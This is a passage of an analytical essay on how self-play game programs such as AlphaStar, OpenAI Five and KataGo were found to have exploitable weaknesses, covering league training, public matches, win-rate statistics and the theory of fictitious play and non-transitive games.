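The sum runs over every player C that the agent could meet, and a larger p makes the agent face difficult opponents more often. If p is 2 and an agent wins 90%, 50% and 10% of its games against three players, it will play about 1% of its games against the first, 23% against the second and 76% against the third.

Suppose an agent always beats 99 players and always loses to one exploiter. If it met all of them equally often, it would face the exploiter in only 1% of its games and could win the other 99% without learning to defend itself. Under the matchmaking rule, it would play only the exploiter until it started to win. The rule pushes the agent to improve its worst result rather than its average. But an agent learns little from an opponent that always beats it, so struggling agents use the weight w(1 − w) instead, which favors evenly matched opponents.

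### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each part in smaller experiments on one map, with both sides playing the Protoss race. They rated the agents against a fixed set of test opponents, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603.

Without exploiters, an agent trained by self-play alone reached a rating of 1,519, and one that split its games between self-play and the matchmaking rule reached 1,540. These similar ratings barely reflect how much the two agents differed in their worst results against their own past versions. The self-play agent's lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

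Adding exploiters had a larger effect:

| Agents in the league | Rating of the main agents | Score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column comes from contests between leagues. Each league plays the mix of its members that does best against the other league's best mix, and the score is the expected result. A league of rock players would score zero against a league that also had a paper player, however skilled the rock players were.

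This is good evidence that training against exploiters fixes weaknesses that ordinary self-play leaves. The ratings may overstate the benefit somewhat, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and agents that had trained against exploiters were probably better prepared for them.

Human games mattered even more. Agents trained without any human data reached a rating of only 149, so league training depended on people for many of its strategies.

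Over the full 44-day run, the main exploiters' performance declined, and the main agents beat a growing share of 17 test agents that had been trained outside the league in particular strategies, such as an early rush with cannons. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

But exploiters can also fail because their training goes badly, as happened to some of the adversaries in the nine rounds against KataGo. AlphaStar's main exploiters trained for at most 4 billion steps before each reset, and they always started from a network trained to imitate human play. A harder test would have been to freeze the final main agent and train a new opponent against it for much longer. KataGo's repaired networks failed that kind of test, and Vinyals and colleagues don't report one for AlphaStar.

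### The matches against TLO and MaNa

An earlier version of the league produced the agents that beat the professionals TLO and MaNa. The matches took place on December 12 and 19, 2018, and DeepMind kept the results secret until January 24, 2019, according to a timeline in Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019).

The professionals met a different agent in each game, so a weakness MaNa noticed in one game might be gone in the next. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report and discussion on the StarCraft site TL.net, mentions one agent that built many Disruptors, an explosive unit, while others relied on Stalkers, which shoot from a distance and can teleport short distances. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) quotes David Silver, one of the project's leaders, as saying that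 the team had picked the "least exploitable set of five agents" in the league. This was the mix that other league members could exploit least, but an outside opponent might still exploit it.

On the day of the announcement, MaNa played his live game against the prototype that had to use a camera. AlphaStar had the stronger start, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*. It was building a large army of Stalkers. MaNa scouted this and prepared an army of Immortals, which are effective against Stalkers.

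News reports and comments by people who watched the game agree on roughly how he won. He kept using a Warp Prism, a flying transport, to threaten AlphaStar's base with a few Immortals, and AlphaStar kept turning its army back to defend. One reader of Jeffrey's *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II* commented that AlphaStar responded to an attack on any base with all its units, which prevented it from attacking.

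AlphaStar chased the transport with three Oracles, which can't attack flying units. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that a single Phoenix, which can shoot them, would have been enough to stop the transport.

The interruptions slowed AlphaStar's economy while MaNa built up his army, and he then attacked with everything he had. In a live discussion that gwern posted, one viewer recalled the commentators asking where AlphaStar's units were. A TL.net poster who watched the replay thought AlphaStar had been ahead before the Warp Prism appeared, and that it became indecisive when MaNa's army approached its second base.

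Synced's version differs in saying that MaNa used Stalkers for the diversions, but the TL.net report makes it more likely that the Stalkers going back and forth were AlphaStar's. Another poster in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* wrote that MaNa denied that the Immortal drop had won him the game. This would fit the other accounts if the drops gained him time and his main army then won the decisive battle.

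One participant in the TL.net discussion argued that AlphaStar did respond to the Warp Prism, but the problem was that it did so in the same way every time. That would make the problem similar to KataGo's mistake with rings. But MaNa beat this agent only once, so his win doesn't show that he could have done it again.

Korzekwa considers three possible reasons for the loss: the agent had trouble with the camera, it had trained too briefly, or AlphaStar had always had obvious flaws that a skilled player could find within a few games. He thinks the first two mattered most. The agent seemed worse than earlier agents at dealing with events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained only about as long as the agents that beat TLO, which lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

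However, DeepMind's internal ratings put the camera version above 7,000, well above both professionals. If those ratings were right, a lack of training shouldn't have mattered much against MaNa. But the ratings came from games within the league, and Korzekwa notes that nobody outside DeepMind knew whether any league agent had learned to use repeated drops. If MaNa had tried the same plan against the December agents, the result would have helped show whether the flaw was new.

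### AlphaStar on the European ladder

In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard let European players opt in to meeting AlphaStar in ordinary ranked games, which players call the ladder. AlphaStar now played all three races, used a camera, and had tighter limits on its actions. DeepMind tested it at three stages: after imitation alone, after 27 days of league training, and after 44 days. The midpoint agents reached the top 0.5% of players. Vinyals and colleagues give these results for the final agents:

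| Race | Rating | Share of players outranked | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 |

All three ratings were in the Grandmaster range, above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on average. They were still lower than those of leading professionals. As a check on their method, Vinyals and colleagues calculated a rating for TLO, whom the game's own system rated at 6,336. Their formula gives the higher-rated player a winning probability of

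Φ(d / 568)

where d is the difference in ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, someone with TLO's rating should win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. With only 30 games for each race, the ratings could easily be off by 100 points or more.

The final agents lost 29 of their 90 games, but losses alone are poor evidence of blind spots at this level. Mistakes that a human of the same rating wouldn't make would be better evidence, especially if an opponent could provoke them.

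Players reported many such mistakes, usually without knowing which version they had played. Korzekwa looked at replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar, in which the agents sometimes blocked themselves into their own base with buildings, crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach an enemy, or stuck with tactics that weren't working. The LessWrong commenter who criticized the Oracles said that ladder agents also scouted little and didn't switch to different kinds of units during a game.

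In one game, AlphaStar played Terran, a race that can lift many of its buildings off the ground, and trapped its new units behind its own factories. It destroyed one of the factories instead of lifting it out of the way, then started rebuilding it before the units could get out. The released replay is from the midpoint agent, so an agent in the top 0.5% could still make a mistake that a casual player would find absurd. The final agent was only moderately stronger and may have made similar mistakes, but this game is not evidence that it did.

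People had already noticed AlphaStar's lack of scouting in the January games, and one TL.net poster offered a plausible reason for it. Scouting immediately takes a unit away from other work, and the information helps only a player who can adapt to it. An agent that always follows the same plan therefore gains nothing from scouting. But without scouting, it has little chance to learn how to adapt, so it would have to learn both skills together.

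There is less evidence about the final agents. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* cites Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs, as saying that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. MaNa told DeepMind that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". Neither described a particular way to beat the final agents.

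### Did speed hide strategic weakness?

A StarCraft player with a worse plan can still win by controlling units better in battle. DeepMind initially attributed AlphaStar's December wins to better decisions rather than speed, because the program averaged about 280 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 390. A few days later, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either of the program's professional opponents.

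Such bursts can be invisible in an average. Irpan (2019), a machine learning researcher, reports that the agents were limited to 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, with lower limits over longer periods. An agent could therefore use all 50 actions allowed in five seconds within a single second, a rate of 3,000 per minute. Irpan says viewers saw bursts of 900 and 1,500 actions per minute, faster than any human had been known to play.

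Korzekwa compared the fastest five-second periods in AlphaStar's games against MaNa with those in 15 other professional games. MaNa's peaks in the second game came early, when he switched rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving useful orders. AlphaStar's came during battles, when every action mattered. The professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and Korzekwa doubted that any exceeded about 450 once unimportant actions were excluded. AlphaStar needed a peak of nearly 500 even in its slowest win against MaNa.

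He concludes that speed probably decided the match. He isn't certain, because he had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat and he wasn't an expert player. The December agents also didn't have to move a camera, which made it easier for them to fight in several places at once.

Irpan describes how this advantage could have hidden a strategic weakness. Immortals normally overcome an army of Stalkers in the end, but AlphaStar controlled its Stalkers so well that it could win before that happened. In the fourth game it even used them to destroy MaNa's Immortals. If good control alone wins enough games, training puts little pressure on an agent to learn a sounder strategy. Irpan suggests tightening the speed limits to see whether AlphaStar would learn something new.

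The experiments by Vinyals and colleagues give some support to this idea. They trained agents under different limits and compared their ratings:

| Limit on actions | Rating |
|---|---|
| One quarter of the usual limit | 1,419 |
| Half the usual limit | 1,536 |
| Usual limit | 1,540 |
| Twice the usual limit | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Surprisingly, the agents became weaker when they could act faster. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have learned more about precise unit control and less about varied strategies, but they don't test this directly. The table also shows that agents limited to half the usual number of actions performed almost as well, at least in these smaller experiments.

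The final agents could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, although the game's counter might record one of these as up to three. Their fastest bursts were much slower than those of human players. TLO, who had become a coauthor of the study, said AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman, and that it could miss things when he attacked in several places. So excessive speed is unlikely to explain the Grandmaster ratings. The agents may still have had some advantage in precision, since they could select and target units outside the camera view in ways that people can't, though in TLO's experience they didn't seem to exploit this.

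The December agents beat two professionals 10–0, while the slower final agents rated below TLO. One would expect this if speed had hidden strategic weaknesses in December. But the final agents also had to use a camera and play on several maps against all three races, so the difference can't be attributed to speed alone.

### What anonymous play left untested

AlphaStar played on the ladder under anonymous account names, so its opponents could not prepare for it and usually did not know they were playing a program. DeepMind wanted to measure how well it played against people who treated it as an ordinary opponent.

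Some players identified AlphaStar even though it played anonymously. According to Scientific American, they noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and that replays showed actions a human could hardly perform. Korzekwa writes that Lowko, a Dutch streamer, became suspicious near the end of a match he won. In the replay, he saw that his opponent had never used control groups, the shortcuts that strong players rely on to select their units. DeepMind ended the midpoint test early after AlphaStar lost its anonymity, then spread the final games over several accounts to make it harder to identify.

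This secrecy made the ratings a more reliable measure of average strength but left worst-case strength largely untested. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder games do not directly measure AlphaStar's "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". In the attacks on KataGo, by contrast, Pelrine could study the adversary's games and then play the same bot repeatedly. AlphaStar's opponents in December faced a new agent each time, MaNa played one game against the camera version, and the ladder players didn't know when they were facing AlphaStar.

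The lack of a known, repeatable way to beat the final AlphaStar is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. DeepMind released the replays of its ladder games, so anyone can look for apparent weaknesses in them. But to find out whether one is a real blind spot, a player would have to provoke the same mistake repeatedly in games against the same agent.

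## OpenAI Five and the Dota 2 players who learned to beat it

OpenAI twice invited players to try to beat its Dota 2 programs, whereas DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity from most of its opponents. In 2017, OpenAI let players challenge a one-on-one bot, and they soon found simple tricks that beat it. OpenAI (2019) said it had known that clever strategies could beat that bot, but not to what extent they could also beat OpenAI Five, so it held public games in April 2019 to find out.

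### Varying the training games

OpenAI Five trained partly against its own older versions so that it wouldn't forget how to beat strategies it had stopped using. Berner and colleagues gave each past version i a score q(i) and chose it with probability

P(i) = e^q(i) / Σ e^q(j)

where the sum runs over all N past versions. When the program beat version i, the system lowered q(i) by 0.01 / (N · P(i)). When it lost, the score stayed the same. If all versions are equally likely, one win makes the beaten version about 1% less likely to come up again, so the versions that still cause trouble gradually take over. But the pool contained only earlier stages of the same program. It had nothing like AlphaStar's exploiters.

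OpenAI also randomized game conditions during training. According to OpenAI, its first Dota agent beat other bots in March 2017 but got confused against people. The team then varied the units' health, speed and starting level, and the agent started to beat people. Later, when a test player was consistently beating the one-on-one bot, the team increased the variation and the player began to lose.

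For OpenAI Five, the team also randomized the heroes on each side and the items they bought. Early agents always lost to Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, and would have learned to avoid it for good, so OpenAI randomized its health between zero and the full amount. Agents could then sometimes kill it and learn that this was worthwhile.

A third change was to assign heroes to lanes at random and penalize them for leaving. Three lanes connect the two bases, and small computer-controlled units called creeps march along them to attack the enemy's buildings. OpenAI made the change because all five of its heroes had at one stage stayed together in a single lane, giving up the resources in the other two.

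The test player's story is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no win rates for it. Berner and colleagues ran a controlled test of the lane assignments and found little benefit. That test measured the agents' ratings against other agents early in training, so it might have missed an improvement against unusual human play. Randomization is also limited as a remedy because the opponents a program meets in these unfamiliar situations are still versions of itself and play in much the same style.

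OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game that excluded items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI tried training with up to 25 heroes instead of 17, but the program's play with the added heroes had reached only about the 95th percentile of human players when time ran out. Hand-written scripts, rather than the network, chose which items to buy and which abilities to improve. They also controlled the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

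### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI brought its first bot to The International, Dota 2's annual world championship, in August 2017. In a one-on-one game, a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot beat the top professional Arteezy 10–0, the leading one-on-one player Sumail 6–0, and the former world champion Dendi 2–0. Sumail called it unbeatable, but he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

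A few days earlier, a professional called Pajkatt had won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand stores charges when enemies use their abilities nearby, and its owner can use those charges to heal. Pajkatt drew the bot into a fight it would normally have won, then healed himself with the wand and won. The bot was usually very good at predicting the outcome of a fight, but OpenAI had limited its training games to a few dozen sets of items, and none included an early wand.

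OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the list and continued training. Later that week, Sumail noticed that the bot was attacking from places where he couldn't see it. Attacks from out of sight don't add charges to the victim's wand, a rule OpenAI's team hadn't known about. The bot had probably discovered it by playing against copies of itself that owned wands.

The bot also found and closed another gap through self-play. It began luring other copies into attacking too aggressively by losing a lot of health in the first minutes of each game, which at first looked like a fault. With more training, the copies were able to learn to counter the trick because every part of it, unlike the wand, already existed in their games.

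OpenAI then set the bot up at The International for anyone to play. People played more than 1,000 games against it and found three ways to win:

- **Pulling creeps.** The player went behind the bot's towers and got its creeps to chase them as soon as they appeared. Repeating this led dozens of creeps around the map instead of along the lane, and the bot's tower eventually fell because it had lost their support.
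- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player had to use the resulting lead to get a second.
- **Attacking at the first level.** Several very strong players killed the bot early by landing three to five of their hero's "raze" attacks in quick succession.

The first two tricks relied on situations that the bot had probably rarely encountered. The third took a lot of skill, so it is weaker evidence of a blind spot. OpenAI said it could fix all three much as it had fixed the problem with the wand. It was more worried about the five-player game, where such tactics are a normal part of play and OpenAI couldn't hope to list every odd situation in advance. Not every odd tactic worked, even against the 2017 bot, which ignored a courier that one player sent in to distract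 it.

### From two losses to the win over OG

OpenAI Five's early results against strong teams were mixed. Berner and colleagues list its main matches against strong teams from August 2018 onward as follows, with the length of each game in minutes:

| Date | Opponent | Games OpenAI Five won | Games it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Five top players, four of them current or former professionals | 22, 25 | 36 |
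| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 17 | 49, 39 |
| August 22, 2018 | paiN Gaming | none | 52 |
| August 23, 2018 | Chinese star players | none | 46 |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 49, 48, 32 | none |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 24, 25, 28, 26 | none |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 17, 32, 28 | none |
| April 13, 2019 | OG | 38, 21 | none |

OpenAI Five lost the third game on August 5 because the audience picked its heroes and deliberately gave it a bad combination (OpenAI, 2018). Before play began, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. It correctly evaluated its poor position, whereas a program with a blind spot predicts a win.

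OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games at The International on August 22 and 23. A third party had chosen the heroes. OpenAI had also removed a rule that gave each hero its own indestructible courier. The extra couriers had delivered a constant supply of healing items, so the program had learned to keep attacking when a human team would have had to retreat and recover. It had only six days to train with a single courier. OpenAI didn't blame the losses on this change, but thought the program needed more training, fewer bugs and less scripting.

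The August games suggest a more specific problem with long games. All five losses lasted more than 35 minutes, while the three wins took 25 or less. Berner and colleagues write that earlier versions relied on large group fights, which often brought quick victories. If opponents avoided fighting at the start, the program could fall far behind and had no way to recover. By October it had improved enough to win 48-minute games, at least against Team Lithium.

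By its match with OG in April 2019, OpenAI Five had trained with eight times as much compute as at The International. OG had won the 2018 championship but had slipped since then, and Irpan (2019) cites a ranking that put it 11th in the world. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose unusual heroes for the first game because it thought the program was bad at dealing with early ambushes and unpredictable play. About five minutes in, OG killed several of the program's heroes, and the program's estimate of its chances of winning fell. But at about 18 minutes, the program killed three of OG's heroes in a row and raised its estimate to 95%. It won that game and the next.

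In an interview that Irpan quotes, OG's captain, N0tail, said the team would certainly win at least one of five more games. With fifty games, he thought it would win "very very reliably". He thought he had seen exploitable flaws in how the program handled vision (which parts of the map each team can see). OG had guessed at the program's weaknesses and lost, but it had almost no chance to test and improve its guesses in only two games.

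### The Arena results

OpenAI gave everyone else that chance five days later. OpenAI Five Arena ran for 78 hours, from the evening of April 18 to midnight on April 21, and players could team up with the program or compete against it. Irpan had predicted that with so many people trying, someone would find an odd strategy that the program couldn't handle.

The competitive games ended as follows:

| Outcome | Games |
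|---|---|
| OpenAI Five won outright | 4,075 |
| The human players quit | 3,140 |
| OpenAI Five lost | 42 |
| Total | 7,257 |

The published win rate of 99.4% counts every abandoned game as a win for the program. Berner and colleagues say so in a footnote, and Jeffrey gives the same breakdown in *OpenAI's Dota 2 agents display their dominance over mere mortals*. Among completed games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

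People mostly quit when they were losing, so leaving out abandoned games favors the humans. But some quit as soon as both sides had picked their heroes, before any real play, and a few probably left for technical or personal reasons, so counting all abandoned games as human losses favors the program. The choice barely affects the win rate, but it matters more for judging how much the program was tested. People abandoned 43% of the games, and those games provide little evidence of whether a plan would have worked in the end.

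Several news reports confused these numbers. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs the 99.4% rate with 4,075 wins, although the rate is based on all 7,215 wins. Its title also applies the rate to players, when it is a percentage of games. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* says 42 teams beat the program, but 42 is the number of games it lost. According to OpenAI, 29 teams beat it, or 0.9% of those that took part.

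Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to beat the program, after about 459 games and a little over six hours into the event. If the program had had the same chance of losing each game of the Arena, the probability of it winning that many in a row at the start would have been about 7%. This is weak evidence that its opponents improved or that stronger teams arrived later.

WIN.gg counts three losses in the first 1,000 games. By April 20, the record stood at 1,923 wins and nine losses, according to Motherboard's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019). The program therefore lost 0.3% of the first 1,000 games, 0.6% of the next 932, and 0.6% of the remaining 5,325. The early rise may be chance, since it rests on so few losses. Players were collecting the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. If these weaknesses had been easy to exploit, the loss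 rate should have kept rising, although casual teams unaware of them may have kept joining and held it down.

The people who beat OpenAI Five were unusually good players. GamesBeat reports that the 115 people who beat it in competitive games had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500. According to OpenAI's 2018 figures, a team rated 5,500 was in the 99th percentile.

GamesBeat also gives a win rate of 24% for teams that won at least once, but this is weak evidence that those teams had worked out how to beat the program. At that rate, the 29 teams played about 175 games, or six each. A team that wins one game in six has a win rate of 17% even if the win was a fluke, and the calculation leaves out teams that lost every game.

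The repeated wins are more informative. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. Those 19 wins don't quite fit OpenAI's totals, because they leave only 23 for the other 25 winning teams. The two counts may have grouped players differently. Some people probably won with more than one line-up, since 29 teams of five have 145 places and only 115 players won. By OpenAI's totals, one team had nearly a quarter of the wins, and at least 24 of the other 28 teams won exactly once.

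### How one team won ten games in a row

The team had clearly found a repeatable method, since a team with a 1% chance of winning each game would almost never win ten in a row. Ten straight wins suggest a true win rate of about 70% or more, though this estimate is somewhat inflated because it uses the best streak of the event.

ONE Esports describes the method, which players call split-pushing. A team that split-pushes threatens buildings in different lanes and avoids meeting the enemy in one large battle. The ten-win team combined this with several other tactics:

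1. Its players attacked wherever the program's heroes were not and left when they arrived. If the program's heroes moved together to defend one lane, they left the others exposed.
2. They killed the program's creeps before these could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program couldn't easily reply by destroying the human team's buildings.
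3. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away.
4. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the way to the program's main building was open, they destroyed it before the program had reacted properly to the danger.

This kept the program out of team fights, where it was strongest. Dotabuff (2019), analyzing the match with OG, credits most of the program's success to split-second decisions in these fights, such as which enemy to attack together and how long a hero could survive. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Motherboard that human teams won by gradually building up resources and, most importantly, never fighting the program on fair terms.

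Self-play probably left this weakness uncorrected. OpenAI Five trained against versions of itself, which had favored group fights from early on, so it would seldom have met a team that could win while refusing to fight for a whole game. OpenAI had seen earlier versions fall behind against opponents who avoided early fights. The final version was better at gathering resources when losing, but it still relied heavily on large battles. This explanation fits what OpenAI reported about the program's style, though Berner and colleagues don't say how often split-pushing occurred in training.

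The scripts may have worsened the program's trouble with invisible heroes. Items that reveal these heroes are mostly consumables, which a hero uses up. In Reddit answers that gwern archived, an OpenAI team member said that a script handled consumables and the program didn't really choose when to buy them. Berner and colleagues add that the script stopped buying them after a certain point in the game. According to ONE Esports, Brockman called the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but he counted invisibility among the things the program could still learn. In the ten wins, players may therefore have exploited both gaps in what the network had learned and scripted rules that training couldn't change.

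It is also unclear whether OpenAI Five misjudged these games as badly as KataGo misjudges rings. The program estimated its chance of winning throughout each game, but Berner and colleagues published the estimates only for the first game against OG, not for any Arena loss. A high estimate late in a loss to split-pushing would be good evidence of a blind spot. If the estimate fell steadily instead, the program may have detected that it was losing but lacked an effective response.

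### What 78 hours of public play could test

The Arena was a much better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games. Players knew they were facing a program and could share the tactics they found. WIN.gg reports that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so a tactic that worked once could work again.

Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had discovered the kind of "easy-to-execute exploits" that work on hand-programmed bots. The results support him, since the winners were mostly experts and the ten-win team had to coordinate five players through a difficult plan. He also said the Arena gave OpenAI more confidence that future AI systems could be made hard to subvert, but that is a much broader claim than these games can support. The ten-win streak weakens that claim even for Dota 2, because it shows that a skilled team with the right plan could beat the program reliably.

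ONE Esports also mentions allegations that human players cheated, but it doesn't say who made them or what the cheating involved. Berner and colleagues don't discuss cheating. It was possible because people played online without supervision, and with only 42 losses, even a few dishonest wins would change the count noticeably. They would matter less to the case that OpenAI Five had a real weakness, unless the team with ten wins was the one cheating. That team's method, as described, doesn't require cheating, and it matches Brockman's account of how teams won.

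The Arena produced little play by the standards of machine learning. Even if every competitive game had lasted 45 minutes, the total would have been about seven and a half months, compared with 45,000 years of self-play in training. Training an adversary against a frozen copy of OpenAI Five, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, could have made the search for weaknesses far more thorough, but Berner and colleagues report no such experiment.

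OpenAI trained a second program, called Rerun, from scratch by self-play, using about a fifth of the original's compute. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. In the strict sense, this makes OpenAI Five highly exploitable, since the best strategy against it must win at least as often as Rerun did. But Rerun wasn't trained to beat OpenAI Five and was probably a better player overall, so its wins aren't evidence of a blind spot.

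OpenAI stopped training the program and retired it from competition when the Arena closed, so OG never got its fifty games. Nobody found out whether split-pushing would have spread to ordinary teams or whether professionals would have learned to win regularly.

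## Why self-play leaves gaps, how common they are and which methods reduce them

KataGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five all learned at least partly by playing against themselves or closely related programs, and all three lost to opponents who found a weakness. In theory, self-play can avoid such weaknesses. George Brown described an idealized form of it, called fictitious play, in 1951, and mathematicians later proved that it leads to unexploitable play in two-player zero-sum games.

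### What the theory promises

In fictitious play, each player tracks the opponent's average behavior and plays the best response to it. If b(t) is a player's best response in round t, that player's own average policy changes by the rule

average(t) = (1 − 1/t) · average(t − 1) + (1/t) · b(t)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each policy in such a pair has zero exploitability.

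Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both start with rock, then play the best response to all of the opponent's past choices, switching whenever their last choice ties with another for best. They play paper in rounds 2 and 3, scissors in rounds 4 to 6, rock in rounds 7 to 9, and so on. The exploitability of their average play after n rounds is 1/n, so it is 0.01 after a hundred rounds. A player who responds only to the opponent's latest choice instead cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. Always playing any one of those choices has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

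Real training violates several assumptions of the proof, including that each player finds an exact best response. A later version of the theorem allows approximate responses, but *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) notes that they must become exact in the limit, which reinforcement learning can't guarantee. As long as neither copy of KataGo discovers the ring attack, the responses in its training games fall far short of the best ones, however many games it plays.

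The theorem also applies to the average of all past policies rather than to the latest one. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) points out that updating this average in a game with many turns means going through every situation a player could face, which takes too much computation in a large game. KataGo plays its current network instead. This shortcut may matter less in Go than in poker, because a perfect Go player doesn't need to mix strategies.

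The most important assumption for Go is that training covers every relevant position. According to *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019), the version of fictitious play for games with turns has to traverse the game tree to find best responses, and even then it reaches equilibrium only in the limit. KataGo's 57 million self-play games, at about 150 moves each, contained roughly 10^10 positions. Go has about 10^170 decision points, so the network has to generalize to nearly all of them from positions it has seen.

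Timbers and colleagues describe the resulting failures as distribution shift, which means that a program trained on one range of situations has to act in another. An opponent can cause this with legal moves, either on purpose or by playing badly.

Self-play can also keep a gap hidden, because both copies of the network share the same misjudgment. Suppose KataGo's network gives the attacker a 1% chance of winning in a position where surrounding a ring would win. Because of that estimate, neither copy attacks or defends the ring, so the game ends without a capture and the result appears to confirm the estimate. Random exploration will sometimes start the attack, but the attacker may then need many more moves that the network also rates as pointless.

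Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found and removed any exploit that was easy to discover. The ring attack is consistent with this because, although a strong amateur can learn it, nobody is known to have used it before a long training run found it.

*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) notes that fictitious play is not guaranteed to converge in general-sum games, where one player's gain is not always another's loss.

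### Does strong play become more transitive?

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with a theory that predicts fewer cycles among strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares a game's strategies to a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how much the strategies at one level beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, among mediocre strategies, and narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everyone.

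Czarnecki and colleagues prove that games such as Go can contain enormous cycles of strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Their argument uses a set of players who spend the opening placing stones in patterns that encode an identity number. Once each player knows the other's number, they look up in a shared table which of them should win, and the other plays to lose. The table can specify any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through every player. This works as long as either side can still win after the exchange. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such players, and Go allows at least 2^1000.

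These players are weak, since they often lose on purpose. The proof therefore supports the wide middle of the spinning top but not the narrow upper end, for which Czarnecki and colleagues rely on experiments with nine games. For most games, they created about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random settings of two kinds of tree search, and added some players that tried to lose. The StarCraft II players came from AlphaStar's training. They included Go only on a 3×3 board.

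To measure the width, the researchers put all the results in a table and found its equilibrium, the mix of players that no other mix can beat. The players in this mix form the top cluster. The researchers then removed those players and repeated the process to find the next cluster. Large clusters mean a lot of cycling. In all the games they measured that people play for fun, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank toward the top.

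*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of games from two online chess servers. Full-board chess is a much better test than 3×3 Go, but the records show how people normally play. Neither the Go nor the chess data included programs trained to beat one particular opponent, so they could not reveal anything like KataGo's adversaries.

Under the spinning-top hypothesis, Go becomes more transitive with skill. Wang and colleagues argue that if this is true, matches involving a player as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. But an adversary beats KataGo, a novice beats that adversary, and KataGo beats the novice. It is unclear whether this cycle refutes the hypothesis.

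It depends on how one reads the theory. If the table contains only these three players, they all belong to the top cluster, as rock, paper and scissors would. If it also includes a perfect player who beats all three, that player forms the top cluster alone and the other three drop into the next one. The top can therefore still be narrow near perfect play, and KataGo may be much further from perfection than its rating suggests. A player in a higher cluster can also lose to one in a lower cluster, because the definition compares whole clusters rather than individual players.

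But the result is strong evidence that cycles can still be a problem for a program far above human professionals, even though the theory might suggest otherwise. Czarnecki and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warn that a learning algorithm may produce highly exploitable strategies, cite the exploits people found in OpenAI Five, and suggest that cycles may be a much bigger problem for algorithms than for people.

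### Attacks on other self-play programs

The attack by Timbers and colleagues on a copy of AlphaZero is the closest comparison with KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that at 800 visits the copy played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. The attacker's network trained for 100,000 steps, compared with 800,000 in AlphaZero's original setup.

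Two groups, working separately on different programs, both found a successful attack. However, an ordinary opponent rated about 110 Elo points higher would also be expected to win 65% of its games. To tell whether the attacker exploited a blind spot at 800 visits, one would also need to know how it does against weak players.

**Poker.** Researchers often measure gains in poker in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. In a two-player game, a player who always folds loses 750 of these units per hand on average, because they alternate between losing a full big blind and half of one.

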